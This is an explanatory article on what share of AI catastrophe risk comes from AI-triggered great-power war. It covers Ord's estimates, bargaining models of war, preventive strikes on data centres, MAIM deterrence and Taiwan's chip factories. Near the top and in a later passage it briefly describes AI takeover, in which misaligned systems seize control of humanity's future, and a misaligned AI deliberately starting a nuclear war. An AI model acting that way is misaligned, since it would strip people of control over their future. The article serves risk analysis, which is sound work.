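# Great-power war triggered by AI as a share of AI catastrophe risk

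## What does it mean to ask what share of AI catastrophe risk is great-power war?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe in more than one way. People might build an AI system and permanently lose control of it. AI might also push nuclear-armed states into a war with each other, possibly with human leaders still giving the orders. Great-power war's share of AI catastrophe risk is the fraction of the total expected harm that comes from such wars, where expected harm means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. That share depends a good deal on what one counts as harm and which wars one attributes to AI.

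### Takeover and war

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans cannot regain it. The usual explanation starts with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match skilled humans at most cognitive work, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all of it.

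Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated the odds of the worst global disasters in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He compares humans with blackbirds and orangutans, which have no say over the future of life on Earth because they lack human cognitive abilities. A machine more intelligent than humanity would take away the advantage that put humans in charge. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he put the chance that someone creates such a machine this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%, which gives a combined chance of about 10%.

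Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a guide for philanthropic donors, defines great powers as states with global interests and the military strength to defend them against their rivals. It names the United States and China, and potentially India and Russia. There is no official list, and Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, chose the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which adds Britain and France and leaves out India. For questions about AI, the United States and China matter most, but Russia also matters because of its huge nuclear arsenal.

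All of these states have nuclear weapons, and some researchers think this is a large part of why great powers have avoided all-out war since 1945. According to the theory of nuclear deterrence, no government will start a war if it expects nuclear retaliation. Each side therefore needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government without one has to fear that a surprise attack could disarm it.

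AI could lead to war by three main routes:

- **Races.** Rival states hurry to develop AI, neglect safety and grow more afraid of each other.
- **Shifting power.** A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless attacks while it still can.
- **Automated escalation.** A crisis gets worse because machines act, or advise humans to act, faster than humans can check.

*Great power conflict*, a long profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers all three. Its author adds that an AI able to track or disable a rival's nuclear arsenal would be highly destabilising, because it would threaten the ability to retaliate that deterrence depends on. He also thinks competition over AI is far from certain to escalate, because states have real opportunities to cooperate on the technology.

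### Only the added risk counts

An AI-triggered war is a war between great powers that would not have happened, or would have been much less likely, without advances in AI or competition over it. Attributing every future great-power war to AI would overstate its contribution to the risk, because great powers also fight for other reasons. 80,000 Hours counts about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, and the United States and China could go to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI.

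Sorting real wars this way would be hard even for historians, since wars usually have several causes. With probabilities it gets easier. Imagine that the chance of a great-power war over some period is 10% without AI and 15% with it. AI has then added 5 percentage points, and a third of the total chance of war is down to AI, even if nobody could point to a particular war and prove that AI started it. In general:

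expected harm from AI-triggered war = (chance of war with AI − chance of war without AI) × loss if war comes

AI might also prevent some wars, for example by helping a government recognise a false alarm, and those wars are subtracted from the total. The formula leaves out the extra deaths that weapons AI helped to develop could cause in a war that would have happened anyway. This harm is also attributable to AI, but it needs a separate term equal to the chance of war without AI multiplied by the extra loss.

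### Deaths, or the whole future

The obvious way to measure the loss in the formula is to count deaths. 80,000 Hours puts the death toll of World War II at about 66 million and thinks a war with today's nuclear arsenals could kill billions. By this measure, a disaster that kills a billion people is one eighth as bad as one that kills all eight billion.

Many people who study these risks instead count existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird lists the forms Ord has in mind as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia. Even a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt, because humanity would still have its long-term future. The idea that a catastrophe could destroy more than the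 people alive at the time was part of the nuclear debate well before AI entered it. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces it to the writer Jonathan Schell in 1982 and the astronomer Carl Sagan in 1983.

Philosophers disagree about what has to be lost in an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether the definition should refer to humanity's potential, meaning what it could still achieve, or to the expected value of its future, which also depends on how likely it is to achieve it. The difference matters particularly for war, because a nuclear war might leave every good future possible but make all of them less likely, for instance by leaving harsher governments in charge. Ord allows for partial losses of this kind. When Koehler suggested to him that a much smaller habitable Earth might lower humanity's chances of leaving the planet,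 he replied that a disaster that halved humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe.

A worked example shows how much the two counts can differ. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts. Suppose that over some fixed period AI adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a great-power nuclear war, that such a war kills 1 billion people, and that 1% of such wars cause permanent loss. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a 2% chance over the same period, kills all 8 billion people, and always causes permanent loss.

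| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Chance that the loss is permanent | Risk of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-triggered nuclear war | 5% | 1 billion | 50 million | 1% | 0.05% |
| AI takeover | 2% | 8 billion | 160 million | 100% | 2% |
| Total | | | 210 million | | 2.05% |
| War's share of the total | | | about 24% | | about 2.4% |

So war accounts for almost a quarter of the expected deaths and about a fortieth of the risk of permanent loss, although every probability of war and takeover stayed the same. It helps to see where the gap comes from. War is 2.5 times as likely as takeover in both columns. Call *r* the badness of one war as a fraction of the badness of one takeover. War's share of the total is then

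2.5*r* / (1 + 2.5*r*)

*r* is 1/8 if we measure harm in deaths and 1/100 if we measure it in permanent loss. Two people could therefore agree on all the odds and still disagree tenfold about how much of the risk is war, because one cares about deaths and the other about the long future. The 1% can mean either that one such war in a hundred ends humanity's prospects for good or that every such war destroys a hundredth of the future's value. The expected loss is the same in both cases.

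The example simplifies by including only war and takeover. AI could also contribute to other disasters, such as a pandemic that terrorists engineer with its help. The example also assumes that a takeover kills everyone, but AI systems might keep people alive without letting them decide anything important. In that case the takeover would still be permanent but would add fewer deaths, so war's share of the deaths would rise. Finally, the example treats war and takeover as separate events, though rivalry or war could hasten a takeover.

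### Ord's estimate for great-power war

Ord made the best-known attempt to quantify great-power war as a source of existential risk. He treats it as a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of other catastrophes, whether or not it is one itself. Two years earlier, Tse had explained the idea by comparing conflict between great powers to tobacco use, which can lead to death in many ways, including lung cancer. Great-power conflict can likewise lead to many different disasters. Some are direct, such as mass starvation after a nuclear war. Tse gives AI as a less obvious example, because states that fear each other may sacrifice safety research to get advanced AI first.

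Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much total existential risk would fall without it. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he estimated that ruling out great-power war for the next century, while leaving the rest of the world as it is, would reduce the total by "something like a tenth", because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1 in 60, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. By comparison, he estimates the risk from all natural causes together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000.

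The 1 in 60 is also far above his estimate for nuclear war alone, which is about 1 in 1,000. Most of the risk he attributes to great-power war must therefore come from new weapons or from governments failing to cooperate when they need to. Founders Pledge modelled five pathways from great-power tension to catastrophe and reached a similar view. Most of the risk in its model came from failures of cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI, which can lead to disaster without anyone launching a missile. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Founders Pledge used subjective estimates and calibrated its model against the few earlier attempts to answer the same question.

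Ord's tenth covers every great-power war, whatever its cause, which is one reason it can't be read as war's share of AI catastrophe risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he quotes his book's definition: "war between any of the world’s most powerful countries or blocs". A war over a disputed Himalayan border would count, even if neither army used AI. His reasoning also covers the threat of war, and in the interview he gives the Cold War as an example of what the button would remove.

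The tenth is also a share of the wrong total for this purpose. Ord's 1 in 6 covers all existential risk, including engineered pandemics (which he puts at 1 in 30), climate change, and dangers nobody has thought of yet. Some of the risk his button would remove has no connection with AI, such as the risk from biological weapons that great powers develop out of fear of each other.

The 1 in 60 for war also can't be compared directly with the 1 in 10 for AI. Part of the 1 in 60 may already be included in the 1 in 10, since peace between the great powers would presumably make an AI takeover less likely as well. Ord says that risk factors overlap and need not add up to one. He labels the 1 in 10 "unaligned artificial intelligence", and Aird could not tell whether this covers only systems that seize control or also what Aird calls structural risks, such as AI that destabilises nuclear strategy while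 doing exactly what its users want. If it covers both, the 1 in 10 already includes some AI-triggered war.

Ord's numbers still suggest a rough ceiling of about 17%. Suppose that AI triggers all of the wars behind the 1 in 60. If the 10% for AI already includes all of that war risk, war is 1.7 points out of 10, or about 17% of the risk of permanent loss from AI. If the two don't overlap, war is 1.7 points out of 11.7, or about 14%. The true share on his numbers should be below 17%, because some of those wars would happen without AI.

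This upper bound is uncertain, though. Ord warned that each estimate in his table could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, and Aird thought even that suggested more precision than anyone can have on such a subject. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly from war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range. Conditions have also changed since Ord wrote the book, when war between great powers within the decade seemed almost unthinkable to him. About four years after it came out, he judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and that the race to build advanced AI had intensified.

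All of this concerns permanent loss. Ord's figure of a tenth is little help to someone who counts deaths, because a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would add nothing to it unless the war also damaged the long-run future.

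## Why would a shift in power caused by AI lead to war and not to a settlement?

Suppose AI is about to make one great power much stronger than another, and both governments know it. The shift in power does not by itself explain why they would go to war. Both governments know beforehand that they would lose lives and money in a war, and they could avoid those losses by agreeing to roughly the same terms without fighting.

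The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates why war is puzzling with two players who must divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting would therefore get each of them $30 on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than that. The same is true when one player is stronger. A player with an 80% chance of winning would get $60 on average from fighting and its opponent would get nothing, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger player between $60 and $100. Even an extreme imbalance of power, by itself, is a reason to expect a lopsided deal rather than a war.

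Fearon identifies three things that could keep rational governments from reaching a settlement. They may have private information that they can't credibly share, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide. AI could make all three problems worse, though probably not equally.

### Hidden strength

If both players are certain that they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its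 own troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

Plain warnings often fail too, because governments have an incentive to bluff. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had expected bluster and discounted the warning. A government can make its threats more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that such steps can make war more likely.

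A state with a secret lead in AI would be in much the same position as Japan. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers an AI takeoff, a period when AI automates scientific research, and all technology, including military technology, advances much faster than before. He expects governments to have more secrets then, and more valuable ones. A state might believe it has a decisive technology but be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its rival a chance to learn and respond. The rival might also fear an insurmountable lead that doesn't exist.

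Governments can keep track of nuclear weapons more easily than AI, because they can count missiles and write treaties around the numbers. The political scientist Sarah Kreps draws this contrast in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She writes that progress in AI is embedded in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which outsiders can't easily assess.

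Two governments with the same facts could still disagree about who would win a war because the question is hard. Fearon suggests that this may matter more than secrets do. A rational leader should become less confident of victory when an enemy refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader did. The problem could be severe with AI because no one has experience of a war in which great powers use AI far more advanced than today's. Cotton-Barratt expects leaders to struggle with the implications of the latest technologies, let alone those due within a year.

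### Promises that a stronger state would break

A shift in power can lead to war even if both governments agree exactly on how strong each is now and how strong each will be next year. The rising state would like to promise restraint, so that its rival doesn't attack while it still can. But once the rising state is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and there is no world government to force it to. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. The result may be a preventive war, which a state starts now to stop its rival from becoming stronger later.

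In Fearon's account, a declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival can dictate the terms. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even without invading, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, and Germany would have had little reason to trust a Russian promise not to do so. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

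Power often shifts between states, usually without war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift is both large and fast. In a simple example with made-up numbers, two states divide benefits worth 100 in every period, and each values a benefit one period later at 90% of its present value. The whole stream is then worth 1,000 today. If the states fight, each loses 100 and the winner gets all the benefits permanently. A state with even odds of winning can therefore expect 400 from fighting now, because an even chance of 1,000 is worth 500 and the war takes away 100.

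Suppose that the rival's odds of winning will rise to 80% in the next period. From then on, the rival can get 700 by fighting (800 minus 100), so nobody will believe its promise to settle for less. This leaves at most 300 for the declining state. Even if the rival gives up the whole 100 in the current period, peace is worth at most 370 to the declining state (100 plus 0.9 times 300). Fighting now is worth 400, so it fights. This happens even though both states know all the numbers and would be better off sharing the benefits equally forever, which would be worth 500 to each.

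| Rival's odds rise to | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in one period | 100 | 400 | 370 | War |
| 70% in one period | 100 | 400 | 460 | A deal can hold |
| 80% in one period | 200 | 300 | 460 | A deal can hold |
| 80% over three periods | 100 | 400 | about 490 | A deal can hold |

In the last row, the rival's odds climb to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. The final balance of power is the same as in the first row, but the declining state can keep all the benefits for three periods before its rival reaches full strength, which is enough to make peace worthwhile.

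Powell puts the condition in general form. Let *B* be the total value of the benefits, *M*₁ what the rising state can get by fighting, *M*₂ what the declining state can get, and *δ* the discount factor (0.9 in the example). Peace fails if

*δM*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The left side measures how far power is shifting, and the right side measures what the two states together save by not fighting. In the first row of the table, the shift is 230 and the saving is 200, so there is war. If the rival's odds rise only to 70%, the shift falls to 140. If each state would lose 200 in a war, the saving rises to 400. Either change makes the shift smaller than the saving, which removes this reason for war.

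The three peaceful rows are optimistic because they show the most that peace could offer. In Fearon's own model, the stronger state drives the hardest possible bargain. A rival with 70% odds would then leave the declining state only the 200 it could get by fighting at that point. Peace would be worth 280 in all, so the declining state would fight now for 400. The tipping point for the rival's odds drops from about 77% to about 57%. If the shift takes the rival's odds to somewhere between those two figures, war or peace depends largely on whether the rival will show restraint or can find a way to bind itself to it.

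AI could produce the kind of shift that can lead to war in this model. Cotton-Barratt notes that states mostly keep their commitments today because they will have to deal with each other again, and those they cheat can retaliate. A state that got far enough ahead, particularly with technologies its rivals didn't know about, might be able to take over the world, leaving nobody able to punish it. A rival that foresaw this might see no better option than war, perhaps beginning with a strike on AI projects. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and also wrote for the RAND collection, thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. If the advantage took decades to build up, this reasoning would be much less alarming.

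Conceding a source of power can be risky for a state because its rival can use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. The two countries went to war. A government asked to give a rival AI chips, or the inner workings of its best models, would have a similar worry.

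Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations for war, since governments can usually compensate each other with money or link one issue to another. Powell goes further and treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. Two states that can't divide a territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and save the cost of fighting. They don't because the loser might refuse to hand it over. Cotton-Barratt also thinks indivisibility rarely matters much, but he can imagine new cases, for instance if one side vehemently opposed anyone introducing powerful AI and others were set on developing it.

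### The cost of nuclear war

The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring about nuclear war. If war costs each side 500 in the example, a state with even odds gains nothing by fighting and would do better with any peace that leaves it something. The damage from a nuclear war would outweigh almost anything governments quarrel over. For a shift in power to cause one, leaders would have to expect the fighting to stay limited, or hope that AI would protect them from retaliation, an idea that Fearon has since disputed in his chapter of the RAND collection. They might also believe that they would lose everything if they lost the AI race, and then even a terrible war could seem the better gamble.

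The destructiveness of war is also a problem for another of Powell's explanations, in which states fight because deterrence is expensive, even without a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one patient state prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides together spend on defence. An endless AI arms race could be extremely expensive, but it would hardly consume as much as a nuclear war would destroy.

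Leaders might also choose a war that is bad for their country. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer fighting to a good settlement if victory would improve its chances of staying in power. Cotton-Barratt fears that AI could weaken some of the restraints on such leaders. A dictator who hoped to rule with machines instead of human supporters would have less reason to care that nuclear war is unpopular, and even elected leaders might come to believe that voters would no longer decide their future.

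Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's theory is therefore more useful for judging whether AI would raise or lower the odds of war.

### How AI could make a settlement easier

Kreps argues that AGI could lower the chances of war. She thinks uncertainty destabilises great-power relations more than speed or power does, because most crises escalate when governments misread each other. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. On this view, the most dangerous time for AI is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and getting through it quickly could be safer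 than prolonging it.

She imagines AGI mainly as a forecasting tool. It might estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade, or the chance that a proxy conflict escalates. Governments and companies could build separate systems but agree on how to test them and which assumptions to use, so that rivals would at least start from similar forecasts of a move's consequences. Other governments could monitor AI development without seeing a developer's code by tracking computing power and energy use and by auditing hardware.

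Brundage draws the opposite lesson about speed. He writes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on strategic ideas, diplomacy and measures to build confidence between the two militaries. Rapid progress in AI might leave no time for this, and competition tempts companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps also assumes a longer timeline, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

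Kreps's proposal would help most with private information. She assumes that key governments can already observe roughly how AI is progressing, which is a good part of what the proposal needs to achieve, and she admits that a state might gain by hiding its work while others reveal theirs. More importantly, better information does not solve a commitment problem. In the worked example, both states have perfect forecasts, and they fight because of what they foresee. Powell thinks something similar happened in 1939, when Britain went to war after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. Moving quickly through the uncertain period could also make Powell's condition for war easier to meet, if it means that one state pulls ahead quickly.

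Solving a commitment problem requires some way to make promises credible. Cotton-Barratt suggests that an AI system could arbitrate treaties fairly if both sides understood it and gave it enough authority to enforce the terms, though he says AI is a long way from being trusted that much. AI inspectors might also confirm that a rival was keeping its promises without revealing its other secrets. An older method is for the rising state to give away or limit some of its new strength. Fearon points to the European practice of "compensation", under which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. The equivalent for AI might be a cap on computing power or a shared stake in the most advanced systems.

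AI could also create so much wealth that everyone has more to gain from a deal. Cotton-Barratt thinks there should be ways to share it that all parties would clearly prefer to war, as long as the deal shares power as well as money, since many governments value power for its own sake. But in the worked example, extra wealth favors peace only if war would destroy it. Suppose that AI doubles the benefits to 200 from the second period on, and that the winner of a war would collect them all. The case for war would then be stronger than before, because fighting now would be worth 850 to the declining state and peace at most 550. If any war would instead prevent the doubling, fighting now would still be worth 400, but peace could be worth as much as 1,270. A war over Taiwan may be closer to the second case, because TSMC makes a large share of the world's advanced AI chips there.

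Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to grow before anyone has tools that are good enough, and trusted enough, to reduce them. He also gives a reason for concern that applies even if we don't know whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. If AI is equally likely to multiply the annual risk by ten or divide it by ten, the average of the two outcomes is about five times today's risk, because a small risk can rise much further than it can fall. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and he has little confidence in any particular estimate. His analysis also leaves out nuclear wars that a misaligned AI starts deliberately. Even so, he can't say whether misaligned AI, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war is the biggest danger.

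## Would a state attack a rival to stop it building superintelligence?

A government that feared a rival's AI could launch a preventive attack short of full-scale war, such as hacking a data centre or bombing a power station, and hope that the rival would not hit back hard. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end.

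### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework in his newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

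Burdette and Demelash find that a shift in power creates more pressure to attack if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and the most pressure if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. The pressure is much weaker if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a government that is behind has time to catch up.

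A state's decision to attack would depend on what its leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories, because enemies adapt and AGI on the battlefield would meet many of the obstacles that already make wars between great powers hard to win. If policymakers agree, preventive war should be unlikely, but a government that wrongly expected AGI to be decisive might still attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how China could threaten American security if it reached AGI first. Their views on the first-mover advantage shaped how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilise a crisis. Clark warns that people who convince leaders that AI will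 transform the world may also give them a reason to attack.

The second variable, whether an attack would work, depends partly on how developers build AGI. If they need a few gigantic data centres, destroying those could cause a long delay. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity, so that an attacker would gain less. Even a successful strike might only delay the rival, since it would probably still have most of its researchers and their knowledge.

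An attack risks retaliation and a general war. A government also gives up less by holding back if it can steal its rival's methods or catch up by spending more. Leaders who think war with the rival is inevitable may prefer to fight while they are still strong. Burdette and Demelash, like Fearon, also count fear of the demands a stronger rival could make in peacetime as a motive for attacking.

A simple inequality shows how these variables interact. Suppose that leaders see a probability *p* that the rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it to end their country's independence, which would be a loss of *L*. An attack has a chance *q* of preventing this and starts a war that costs *c*. There is also a chance *w* that the two countries will fight an equally costly war later if nobody attacks now. Attacking then looks worthwhile if

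*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *w*) × *c*

Patell and Guest use a simpler version, in which an attack always works and no other war is coming. The table uses made-up numbers and sets the loss of independence at 100.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *w* | *c* | Expected gain from attacking | Expected extra cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 50% | 0% | 30 | 20 | 30 | No |
| War looks likely anyway | 40% | 50% | 50% | 30 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
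| The rival also spreads out its data centres | 40% | 25% | 50% | 30 | 10 | 15 | No |
| War looks likely anyway and would be nuclear | 40% | 50% | 50% | 90 | 20 | 45 | No |

Nuclear weapons greatly raise the chance of success that leaders would need before attacking. In the last row, even leaders who were certain to lose their independence would need a chance above 45%, or above 90% if they saw no other war coming. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might still attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them and that force could prevent this without a general war.

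Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case, the leader attacks the country that is catching up. The leader could be tempted to attack because, as Goldstein and Salib write in Lawfare, a country with AGI might be able to win a war against anyone, but only until its rivals had AGI too. In terms of the inequality, the leader's AI could make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less damaging.

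The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. If the monopoly finding holds, the third phase is the most dangerous. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then not know that it had a monopoly, or that its rival was about to get one.

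Strategy games give some support to the opposite worry, that the state falling behind will attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players act as governments, including those of China and the United States, and other key actors in the AI race. The game's developers say that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and that this has worried them more over time. This is weak evidence about how often it would really happen, because the players don't face the consequences of a real war.

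### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, any state that aggressively seeks to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The idea and the name come from mutual assured destruction, a form of nuclear deterrence.

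A rival would first need spies to find out how far the project had got. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the next steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks, with the threat of further military escalation. If every government expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence, and nobody would have to carry out the threat.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates two claims that people often confuse. The descriptive claim is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other, and that people should try to bring this about. The original strategy defended both claims. In *AI Deterrence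 Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued again that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

Suppose China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless. IAPS points out that the descriptive claim still holds only if China acts and the United States then backs down rather than risk a third world war. If China does nothing, the race continues without a war, but war could follow if China acts and the United States refuses to back down.

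Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 50% chance of acting and the United States then has an 80% chance of backing down. The chance of war is 10%. If China becomes certain to act and nothing else changes, the chance of war doubles to 20%. But if the more certain threat also makes the United States 95% likely to back down, the chance of war falls to 5%. Whether MAIM makes war more or less likely therefore depends heavily on how the threatened government reacts, which is hard to know in advance.

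A government can only back down in time if it knows what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, since everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. It is much less obvious when an AI project has become a bid for dominance, because the same data centre could train a commercial product or a superintelligence. If governments set the line too early, they will attack projects that were never a threat, and if they set it too late, sabotage may no longer stop the leader.

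In a related proposal, published in *TIME* in 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that his idea assumes others can detect dangerous progress and that interrupting it would forestall smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on much the same assumptions, and it would have to work without a treaty setting out the rules.

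MAIM also works best if AI projects remain fairly easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This warning conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's advice to make data centres more resilient. Resilience should discourage a government that is only moderately worried about its rival, because it lowers *q*. But a government desperate to stop its rival might have preferred a cyberattack, and resilience could leave a missile strike as its mildest option. Which effect is bigger depends on how frightened leaders are, and Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war is some reason to favour resilience.

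Another possibility is that rivals sabotage each other constantly and the threat of sabotage deters nobody. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. The model becomes less stable when it includes "wonder weapons", repeated interactions or pre-emptive strikes. The effect of repeated interactions is surprising, because they often make cooperation easier. But the results depend on the model's assumed payoffs, and nobody knows the real ones.

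### The record with nuclear programmes

States have attacked unfinished weapons programmes before. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and both attacked Iran again in 2026. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, though both could retaliate in other ways.

These attacks may have achieved little. Iraq went on trying to build a bomb in secret after 1981. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again after the strikes of 2025, which suggests that those strikes had not solved the problem, although the attackers may have had other aims as well. They could risk attacking again because Iran had no nuclear deterrent. An attacker that needed to hit a great power's AI industry repeatedly would take a much larger risk each time.

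China in the 1960s is a closer comparison, because China was a much bigger country and two superpowers considered attacking it. President Kennedy's administration discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet government in 1963, without success. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1969, after deadly border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked how other countries would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. China had a small arsenal by then.

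The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, which is some evidence that states don't usually fight to keep such a lead. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* attributes the restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. Military limits probably mattered too, because the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet army was huge. A country with superintelligence might not face those military limits.

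No state has ever attacked a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop the rival from growing stronger. This suggests that a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be fairly safe from bombing, but only a few cases are relevant. The stakes were also lower when China was developing its bomb in the 1960s. The bomb could make China much harder to attack or coerce, but American leaders had no reason to think it would let China rule the world. Some leaders might think superintelligence would let a rival do that.

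Covert sabotage is more plausible than an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. A state that hacked a rival's AI project could deny it, and the victim could choose not to retaliate openly. Many preventive attacks on AI might therefore add nothing to the death toll from war. War's share of AI catastrophe risk depends on how many of these attacks would escalate, not just on how likely they are.

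### Taiwan's chip factories

AI competition could lead to a war over Taiwan even if nobody attacked a data centre. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a simulation, set in 2026, with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Both sides believed that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable power and wealth. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

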